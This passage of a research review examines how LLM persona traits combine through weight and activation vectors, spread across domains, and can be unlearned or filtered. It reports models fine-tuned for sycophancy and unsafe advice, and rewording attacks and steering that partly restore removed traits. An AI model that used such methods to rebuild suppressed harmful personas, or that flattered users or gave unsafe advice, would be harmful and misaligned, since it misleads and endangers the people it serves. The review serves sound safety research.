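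The shared part is a bigger problem when vectors are added together. If every pair of vectors has a similarity of 0.3, all of it due to one common direction, that direction accounts for 30 per cent of the squared length of a single vector but 68 per cent for the sum of five. The share grows because the common parts line up while the trait parts point in different directions. This would also explain why the damage to instruction-following depended on the total of the five coefficients.

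An easy remedy would be to subtract the "low" copy from the "high" copy instead of subtracting the original model from either. Whatever both copies learned from the dialogues would cancel, just as the topic of the questions cancels in a difference in means.

### Moving a trait to a related model

The vectors also worked in models that had received other training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to play characters such as Beethoven, then merged in vectors for single traits. The high-extraversion vector raised Beethoven's extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked whether he was sometimes shy, the original character described a lonely childhood, while the merged version replied, "Shy? Me? I am not shy."

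An outgoing Beethoven is a fairly good example of an unseen combination, since most text about him probably describes the opposite. But the merge used a coefficient of 0.6 for the character and 1.4 for the trait, and the researchers rated only the trait. In another reply, the merged Beethoven calls himself "a social butterfly" and says nothing specific to Beethoven. A combined persona should keep the character as well as gain the trait, and these ratings don't measure whether it kept the character.

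Vectors learned from English dialogues raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one. Attempts to lower extraversion reduced it by only 0.15 and 0.12. The vectors also changed how a vision model described its feelings about photographs. All these models descend from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their parameters correspond one to one. Adding the same vector to a model of another size or design would be impossible or meaningless.

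Activation vectors can also transfer between related models. Zeng and colleagues found that a trait direction estimated in a related fine-tuned model could have an effect in the original model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a similar transfer for a misaligned persona in Qwen2.5 models.

Traits may transfer this easily because fine-tuning mostly brings out traits the original model already represents. When Sun and colleagues told the original model to show a trait, its activations had a similarity above 0.90 to those of the copy fine-tuned on that trait. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the activations of two closely related models may be very similar whatever the traits. If this explanation is right, the copies learned less about the traits themselves from their separate training sets than about which traits to show. Merging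 the copies would then be more like steering a single model than their separate training suggests.

### Small add-on weights for each trait

Full fine-tuning changes billions of parameters. *Persona Cartography* (2026) uses a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. LoRA leaves each weight matrix fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds on top. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, the setting in the study, the two thin matrices contain about 524,000, or 3 per cent as many. Together, these additions form an adapter, which researchers can scale and add to others:

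new matrix = original matrix + scale₁ × adapter₁ + scale₂ × adapter₂

Scaling an adapter by a negative number inverts it. To combine two adapters, multiplying each adapter's thin matrices comes before adding the products. Adding the matrices first would mix the two traits in ways that neither model was trained for.

The researchers trained an amplifier and a suppressor for each Big Five trait. A teacher model received a short description of the character and wrote replies for the trained model to prefer and replies for it to avoid. They then trained the model further on text in which it reflected on itself in character. Because the same teacher wrote both kinds of reply, the teacher's general style should cancel out, and each amplifier did have a negative similarity to its suppressor, unlike many of the vectors in *Personality Vector*.

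#### Which combinations worked

According to *Persona Cartography*, the adapters combine "approximately additively". In one test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier were used together, and each changed its target trait about as much as it did alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. In another test, the researchers scaled openness and neuroticism adapters up and down, including to negative values, and the two traits moved fairly independently. With one adapter for each of the five traits, Llama usually kept its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, up to a total scale of about 2. The researchers judged replies only for Llama. For the other models, they relied on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire and MMLU.

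The most practical combination was agreeableness with conscientiousness. The agreeableness amplifier alone made Llama comply less often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Adding the conscientiousness amplifier kept much of the benefit with few extra refusals. If the two effects had simply added, most of the extra refusals would have remained, because the conscientiousness amplifier alone hardly affected refusals of harmless requests. The researchers also changed the scales of the adapters, so weaker amplification of agreeableness may explain the result.

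A follow-up, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), casts more doubt on addition. This unreviewed draft, with some experiments still running, describes 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, each trained on a single adjective. Adapters trained on whole Big Five traits mostly behaved as before, with all ten moving their own trait in the right direction and eight moving it more than any other. But ten mixtures of trait directions built from the adjective adapters missed the additive prediction by a median of 53 per cent, about 2.5 times what noise in the judge's ratings would produce. The model was small and each mixture was tested on 24 scenarios, so this doesn't refute the Llama results, but it suggests that additive behaviour in one pair of traits is weak evidence for the same behaviour in another.

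#### Side effects

Some side effects follow from the traits. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply more often with harmful requests, perhaps because the description of agreeableness includes altruism. Other side effects seem to come from the training procedure. As a control, the researchers trained an adapter whose description called for no change in any of the five traits. When a user wrongly corrected Llama, this adapter changed how often the model apologised almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. If every adapter has some of this effect, combining five of them could add it five times.

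One direction in the parameters cleanly separated all ten adapters from the unmodified model, but shifting the adapters along it to remove what they shared made them lose their traits. Simple subtraction may not be able to separate the shared part of these adapters from the parts that carry the traits.

One of their experiments is more relevant to the question about filtered data. They trained adapters on a model that had seen only text from before 1930, after rewriting the descriptions and questions in the language of the time. Some adapters worked, including one that suppressed conscientiousness, but others did not, and the replies were less coherent than those of modern models. They tested the adapters only one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a model can combine traits into a character that its corpus lacked.

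#### Traits that nobody had named

The Big Five describe people, and a language model's dispositions may vary along other dimensions. The researchers therefore had Llama hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated partner playing one of 25 types of person. After each conversation, Llama answered 72 two-option questions. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of answers that tend to vary together.

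It produced four factors, named tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution. They trained two adapters for initiative, an amplifier and a suppressor. The amplifier raised initiative, while the suppressor had a weaker and less precise effect. Both lowered epistemic caution. Reversing a pure initiative direction should also reverse its effect on caution, so this again suggests that the two adapters have something in common.

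Factor analysis can only group answers to the 72 questions, so the search would miss any disposition that none of them touches. The factors also only partly reappeared in other models, so it is too early to treat them as basic parts from which every persona could be built.

### From one domain to others

Even if two trait vectors add perfectly, the traits have to appear in the same conversation to form a persona. If one model has learned to flatter only when it discusses law, and another has learned to give dangerous advice only when it discusses sport, combining the two changes might produce a model that still shows each trait only on its own topic.

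Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a trait spreads beyond the topic of its training data. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to be sycophantic about law or medicine. They varied settings such as the learning rate, and a judge model counted how often the trait appeared in each domain. The two rates followed a simple rule:

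probit(rate in the new domain) ≈ a + b × probit(rate in the training domain)

The probit converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. If *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 per cent of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 54 per cent of the time. For a model that gives unsafe medical advice 98 per cent of the time, the predicted rate for home repair is 76 per cent.

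For a given pair of domains, models from different families fell on roughly the same line. To test this properly, the researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth:

| Trait | Tests | Median R² | Tests with negative R² | Median error in the predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 10.1 points |
| Sycophancy | 40 | 0.94 | 0 | 9.9 points |

An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means no better than using the held-out model's own average, and a negative value means worse than that average. The errors are about equal for the two traits, so the difference in R² may mostly reflect how much the rates varied. An error of 10 points is small enough to tell whether a trait will spread widely, but too large to certify that it will stay rare. The prediction requires first fine-tuning the new model and measuring the trait in the training domain. It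 works only for pairs of domains that researchers have already measured in other models.

Absolute rates also depend on the definition of "unsafe". The judge labelled 25.4 per cent of a large set of replies unsafe under its usual instructions, but only 4.3 per cent under a stricter definition of misalignment from earlier work. The straight-line relationship held under both definitions.

Sycophancy appeared almost as often in new domains as in the one the models trained on, which is encouraging for recombination but worrying for safety. However, in the printed training examples for both law and medicine, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief. If the test questions have the same form, only the topic changed. A trait learned from a cruel character in a novel would have to generalize much further to appear in an assistant's advice.

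Unsafe advice spread less to other domains when the researchers trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. They compared models matched for the rate of unsafe advice in the training domain. Where that rate was at least 50 per cent, the rate in other domains was typically 28 percentage points lower for models with only the last layers trained. So two copies of a model can show a trait equally strongly in the training domain but differ in how useful they would be as parts of a persona. Sycophancy spread about equally whether the researchers trained the first or last layers.

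Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning hardly changed the relationship between domains, but the choice may have a larger effect on the model's activations. In the Qwen2.5 models studied in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, LoRA moved activations towards the misaligned persona's direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. Results for the fully fine-tuned models in *Personality Vector* may therefore not apply to LoRA adapters, even for the same trait.

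### Adding weights or adding activations

Activation vectors take less work to make because they need no training, only contrasting replies and a search for the right layer and coefficient. An experimenter can also change the mixture from one reply to the next. Weight-space vectors need training data and a training run for each trait. Once merged, they need no intervention while the model generates text, and they affect how it processes every token, including the prompt. In a test with 15-turn conversations, the openness adapter from *Persona Cartography* kept openness low throughout, while the effect of a system prompt faded. Limiting activations along a direction also had a lasting effect but slightly reduced coherence.

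Both methods add vectors, but neither guarantees that the effects add. Changes to weights can interact even in a purely linear network. Suppose two successive layers each multiply their input by 1, so an input of 1 stays 1. Training for one trait raises the first multiplier to 1.5, and training for another raises the second to 1.5. Each change alone increases the output by 0.5, but together they increase it by 1.25, to 2.25. The extra 0.25 arises because the second change acts on the result of the first. This interaction occurred in neither training run, and testing the traits separately does not measure it.

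Cosine similarity is also harder to interpret for adapters. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* trained adapters for 40 traits twice, from different random starting values. The two adapters for the same trait had an average similarity of only 0.018, yet the traits had almost the same arrangement relative to each other in both sets. Low similarity between adapters from two laboratories would therefore not be evidence that they affect different traits.

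A few studies compare the two approaches on the same traits, though they test different things:

- In *Personality Vector*, merging five traits tracked the intended strengths better than adjusting neurons did. That method changes selected neurons and doesn't add trait vectors to the residual stream.
- Mukherjee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with an activation vector for unsafe advice. It worked best in the middle layers, and its spread to other domains showed no consistent trend with depth, whereas with training the spread declined steadily in later layers. They didn't combine traits.
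- The draft on 134 adapters compares how the traits are arranged. Similarities between adapters had a correlation of 0.70 with similarities between activation vectors from prompts for the same traits. Using a trait's prompt and its adapter together moved the activations 1.18 times as far as the prompt alone, when adding their separate effects predicts 1.70.
- *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a review of a paper on five traits that AI agents wrote. According to the reviewer, its main result concedes that weight space is no better than activation space once both have the same capacity. The reviewer also criticises its hand-picked traits and says that its results didn't extend to ten, so it is weak evidence for either side.

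A more direct comparison would need little new work, because Sun and colleagues and *PERSONA* both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Big Five traits and questions adapted from the same 44-item questionnaire. Researchers could scale each trait's weight vector and activation vector so that both produce the same score for that trait alone, then add the vectors for several traits within each method and compare how much of each trait remains.

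## Rebuilding a persona that was removed from the model or its data

Developers can try to remove a persona by editing a trained model or by filtering the text before training. An edited model has already learned the persona, which might return if the edit blocks only some of the prompts that elicit it. A model trained on filtered text never learned the whole persona and would have to assemble it from its parts.

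### Editing a trained model

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tested editing on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Their five "personas" are sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil behaviour, so they removed single traits, not whole characters. To measure a trait, they average its score over a model's replies to a question under a system prompt that asks for the trait. They call the trait inaccessible at a tolerance ε if:

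average trait score ≤ ε, for every prompt that requests the trait and every question that gives it an opportunity

No finite test can establish this, because there are unlimited ways to word a prompt, but a single successful prompt refutes it. The main test samples 250 combinations of prompt and question per trait, using questions and wording that the researchers kept out of the training examples.

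Their method, PACE, uses a trait vector as a target for training:

1. The model answers the same questions under a prompt for the trait and under a prompt for a desirable counterpart, such as honest support in place of sycophancy. The difference in means over 400 pairs of replies gives the trait vector.
2. The researchers choose a layer where the vector separates the two kinds of prompt well and where subtracting it weakens the trait.
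3. They train the model's parameters to lower the activation's position along the vector at the last token of a prompt for the trait, just before the reply begins.
4. At the same time, they pull the rest of that activation towards the direction it has under the counterpart prompt.

The loss for the third step is:

erasure loss = max(0, position under trait prompt − position under counterpart prompt + margin)

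If the positions are 7 and 2 and the margin is 1, the loss is 6. The loss reaches zero when training has lowered the first position from 7 to 1. Both parts of the training, erasure and the pull towards the counterpart, matter. In one comparison on Gemma-4-12B, the sycophancy score fell from 99.8 to 40.8 with both, but only to 81.7 with erasure alone and 85.1 with the pull alone.

PACE therefore teaches a model to process a request for sycophancy much as it processes a request for honesty. It directly constrains only one token at one layer and doesn't delete the trait vector. Adding the vector at every token of the reply might bring the trait back, but the reported robustness tests all use prompts, so they don't check this.

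The table gives trait scores before and after the edit, measured with a newly worded prompt for the trait. The paper reports forgetting scores, which are 100 minus the trait scores.

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 96.4 → 0 | 99.5 → 20.4 | 99.8 → 22.1 |
| Hallucinating | 86.9 → 6.4 | 94.8 → 5.8 | 92.1 → 24.5 |
| Impolite | 96.3 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
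| Apathetic | 58.8 → 0 | 78.5 → 0 | 66.6 → 0 |
| Evil | 35.9 → 0 | 16.6 → 2.4 | 73.1 → 2.2 |

The result for evil in Qwen adds little evidence, because the unedited model rarely showed the trait when prompted to. Sycophancy was the hardest trait to remove from the larger Gemma-4-31B, where it still scored 47.2 after a version of the edit that uses less compute.

Older unlearning methods try to make a model forget particular texts, but this isn't enough to remove a trait. Negative preference optimisation made Llama much worse at reproducing its own earlier rude replies, but the impoliteness score fell only from 94.7 to 91.5 because the model was still rude in different words. Gradient ascent seemed to lower the score to 26.3, but the judge could rate only 19 of the 250 replies because the model's text had become incoherent.

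### What came back under new descriptions

The prompts in these tests were designed to describe each trait without naming it, so they already break it into smaller behaviours. One sycophancy prompt, for example, is an instruction to affirm the user's conclusion, flatter the user's judgement and leave out drawbacks. These prompts mostly failed to rebuild the trait. However, the training prompts described it in the same way, so the edit had prepared the model for such lists.

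Li, Shi and colleagues also wrote 50 new questions and five new instructions per trait to test Llama. After the edit, no trait scored above 5, compared with 48.5 to 98 before. This is their cleanest evidence because they had not used these prompts in training or in choosing the settings.

More persistent prompting partly recovered two traits, sycophancy and hallucination. A second language model reworded the text around each question five times, adapting to earlier replies, and the researchers counted the highest of the five scores. Sycophancy rose from 0.5 to 24.5 and hallucination from 9.5 to 29.5. Under the same attack, evil scored 8.5, apathy 1 and impoliteness 0. On the judge's five-step scale, 25 is one step above no visible trait. Taking the highest of five scores raises the average even if the rewording has no effect, so part of the increase may be noise. But the attack was fairly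 mild, because the attacking model was not given the scores and could not change the system prompt.

These experiments don't show whether examples in the prompt or a little further training would restore the traits. The researchers leave fine-tuning to future work and don't list prompt examples among their tests. This is a serious gap because they edit the parameters so that the removal lasts even when someone else controls the model.

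The scores may also overstate how selective the edit is. The desirable counterparts, such as respectful or caring behaviour, are close to how an assistant behaves by default, so a model that ignored every persona prompt would appear to have lost the trait and kept the counterpart. Li, Shi and colleagues state that an edit should preserve unrelated personas, but none of their four measures tests whether it does. Removing impoliteness from Llama also lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 10.5 points, so the edit may have weakened its response to persona prompts in general.

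Individual replies raise further doubts. When a user asked about a variable-rate mortgage, the edited Llama said it could not advise taking one and offered general information. This reply counted as complete forgetting. The edited Gemma told the same user, "Your conclusion is correct and well-reasoned", yet its full reply scored only 25 for sycophancy.

Since each edit removed one trait, the study can't show whether a model could rebuild a character from the traits that remain. Researchers could test this with PACE by replacing the trait vector with a joint direction for, say, charm and cruelty, then steering the edited model with a separate vector for each. If the manipulative character returned, the edit would have removed the combination without preventing the model from rebuilding it.

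### Filtering the training text

Filtering out the data behind a persona can also affect the traits that make it up. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on data containing between 0 and 25 per cent toxic text from the forum 4chan. The rest was a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages.

Li, Chen and colleagues expected a model trained on little toxic text to represent toxicity poorly. A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. The researchers define a feature's entanglement as its highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. In a tiny transformer with twelve features and a four-dimensional residual stream, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and the gap closed as the rare features' share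 of the data grew.

For Olmo, the researchers instead tested how well a linear classifier could detect toxic text from the activations of single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25 per cent 4chan data than with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. This suggests a clearer toxicity direction, but the test doesn't measure how much that direction overlaps with others.

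The effect on steering was much larger. The researchers steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity and had an automatic service rate the output from 0 to 100. The table also gives the model's loss (its prediction error) on ordinary web text; a lower loss is better.

| Steering | No 4chan: toxicity | No 4chan: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
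| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weak steering lowered toxicity by 33 points in the model trained with 4chan data and by only 5 in the clean model, with the same small increase in loss. The 4chan model was less toxic under weak steering than the clean model was under strong steering. Stronger steering damaged the 4chan model more, so the same coefficient may steer that model more strongly. When 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again but were still less toxic than the clean model.

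If the direction works equally well both ways, filtering out toxic text should also make a model harder to steer towards toxicity. Someone trying to rebuild a harmful persona would then have a weaker direction to use. This is an inference, because Li, Chen and colleagues only steered away from toxicity. Filtering would also make it harder for developers to use steering to suppress toxicity that the filter missed or that later training introduced. The clean model still scored 41.4 without steering, so training on cleaned text had hardly removed toxic behaviour.

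The experiment doesn't show that toxicity alone caused the improvement. The 4chan posts also added slang, new topics and extra training data, and no comparison model received the same amount of harmless forum text. The "toxicity" direction may therefore partly represent how people write on such forums.

The result suggests that deleting the text of the charming, patient and cruel manipulator may make the cruelty direction less distinct, because it removes some of the corpus's examples of cruelty, even though other cruel characters remain. If a model trained on the remaining text failed to produce a manipulator, the cause could be a poorly learned trait rather than the missing combination of traits.

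### Recognising a character instead of building one

A persona could also return through facts that are individually harmless. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a notorious dictator's favourite composer, diet and birthplace, but leaves out his name and politics. If the model then starts to express his politics, it has probably linked the facts to him and adopted the rest of his character from what it learned in pretraining.

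That would be dangerous, but it would not be evidence that separately learned traits combine. A control would be to fine-tune a second copy of the model on equally specific facts about an invented person. If harmful views appear only with the real dictator's facts, the model is retrieving a character it had already learned. Thoroughly filtering the dictator out of the training data could prevent this, since the model would have no such character to retrieve. Prompts are ambiguous in the same way, because a request for someone charming, patient and cruel may retrieve a villain from a novel rather than combine the three traits.

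### Two traits in one prompt

Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, used prompts to combine Big Five traits in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They had another language model merge two single-trait prompts into one, mostly choosing traits with compatible tendencies. Qwen then answered the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 120-item one, both scored from 1 to 5.

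In all nine pairs, both traits moved in the intended direction on both questionnaires, though some moved less than they did alone. The model scored 3.4 on extraversion without a personality prompt, 5.0 with high extraversion alone, and 4.5 in each of the four pairs that included it, keeping about 70 per cent of the gain.

The most informative pair is high neuroticism with high conscientiousness, because each prompt alone lowers the other trait. These are the scores on the shorter questionnaire, with a prediction that adds the two prompts' separate effects:

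| Prompt | Neuroticism | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88 | 3.33 |
| High neuroticism | 4.50 | 2.11 |
| High conscientiousness | 2.13 | 4.56 |
| Both, as addition predicts | 3.75 | 3.34 |
| Both, as measured | 4.50 | 4.67 |

The merged prompt did better than adding the trait vectors. The model may have interpreted the prompt as a description of one coherent person, perhaps an anxious perfectionist, and inferred how the traits fit together, a step that vector addition lacks.

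However, the model may simply have recognised which trait each item measures, as in other questionnaire studies, and answered according to the relevant half of the prompt. The result also depends on the questionnaire. On the longer one, neuroticism scored 3.42 in this pair, compared with 4.29 when prompted alone and 3.17 without a prompt, so it lost nearly 80 per cent of its gain. The anxious perfectionist, like the anxious inventor, is also probably familiar to the model from its training text.

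### Profiles with 26 attributes

Real characters have many more than two attributes, and models seem to lose most of them. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 fictional profiles with 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and personality. They drew the attributes at random and discarded inconsistent profiles, so many combinations should be unusual.

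They compared the models' answers to the 44-item questionnaire with those of 2,058 people in the United States. Coverage is the share of these people with at least one simulated persona close to them, where "close" depends on how near the person's human neighbours are. Complexity is an estimate of the number of independent ways in which nearby answers vary.

| Population | Coverage | Complexity |
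|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 |

Most of the models turned varied profiles into a few clusters of similar answers. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers varied greatly, but almost all of that variety lay outside the human range, and the model followed its assigned traits poorly. Simulating more people barely helped, and neither did training on more characters. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on literary characters, still gave the neutral answer 83.7 per cent of the time.

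The choice of profiles could explain some of the clustering, since the researchers set each personality trait to low, neutral or high, while real people vary continuously. But Qwen3-32B also produced separate clusters when Xiao and colleagues gave it profiles of the human participants.

This doesn't contradict the results for pairs of traits. In five of the eight models, the rank correlation between assigned and measured trait levels was above 0.9 when the profile set all five traits. These models followed the trait instructions but lost much of what distinguishes people with the same trait levels. When they introduced themselves, the eight models mentioned their gender in 89 per cent of cases on average, but their age in 30 per cent and their social class in 23 per cent.

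The models also exaggerated the differences between personas. Personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by more than 6 standard deviations in every model that followed its instructions closely, and by 13.7 in Qwen3-32B. Xiao and colleagues compare this with human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because those groups were not chosen for having the trait. If trait scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of people differ by about 4 standard deviations by the same measure. The models that followed instructions closely still exceed that by a factor of about two to three.

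The study's main measures also pool all the profiles, so they provide little information about unusual combinations in particular. Xiao and colleagues briefly mention that models refused outright in extreme cases. As with gpt-oss-20b and evil, a refusal isn't evidence that the model couldn't portray the character.

### A direct test

A direct test would control the training data from the start. Researchers could write or select text about characters who vary in charm and cruelty, then train the same small model on four versions of a corpus:

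| Corpus | Charming characters | Cruel characters | Characters who are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | yes | yes |
| Combination withheld | yes | yes | no |
| Voice withheld | yes | yes | only as others describe them |
| Cruelty withheld | yes | no | no |

The main comparison is between the full corpus and the one with the combination withheld. The "voice withheld" corpus tests whether training on text about manipulators is enough for a model to imitate one. The corpus without cruelty is the baseline, because a prompt or a generous judge can make almost any model look somewhat cruel.

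Whenever the researchers remove a character who is both charming and cruel, they should add one who is only charming and another who is only cruel, so that each trait appears in the corpus as often as before. They should also remove some neutral text to keep the corpus the same size. Without this balancing, the filtered model might simply have weaker trait directions, as the Olmo results suggest.

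Filters also miss some documents, so the researchers could put 10, 100 or 1,000 documents featuring manipulators back into separate copies of the filtered corpus. If even 100 made no difference, a few overlooked documents could not explain a successful reconstruction. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with other pairs of traits, including some that rarely occur together in fiction, because charm and cruelty may combine unusually easily.

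All the models should then face the same attempts to bring out the persona:

- Prompts should describe the traits and how they relate without naming a known character. Xiao and colleagues warn that models without further training after pretraining can't reliably follow persona instructions, so every model would need the same instruction training, on data that also lacks the persona.
- Steering should add vectors for charm and cruelty, extracted only from characters with one of the two traits. The researchers should tune the coefficients equally hard for every model and include random vectors of the same length.

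Human raters who don't know which model wrote a reply should judge whether it is charming, whether it is cruel, and whether the charm serves the cruelty. A reply counts only if it meets all three criteria. Suppose the full model produces such replies 60 per cent of the time and the model without cruelty 5 per cent. A rate of 55 per cent in the model that never saw the combination would be strong evidence that it assembled the persona from separate traits, while 8 per cent would be evidence against this. If its replies were often both charming and cruel but the charm rarely served the cruelty, the model would have combined the traits without building the character. If even the full model rarely produced the persona, the test would be uninformative, and the researchers would need a larger model.

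To connect this test to unlearning, the researchers could use PACE to remove the manipulator from the model trained on the full corpus. They could then briefly train this edited model and the model that never saw him on the same few examples. If the edited model recovered the persona much faster, the edit would have hidden the persona without erasing it.

A well-funded university group could run the experiment. Li, Chen and colleagues trained each Olmo model in under 12 hours on 16 H100 processors, so training on four corpora with three random seeds each would take about six days on the same hardware. The extra corpora and pairs of traits would multiply that time.
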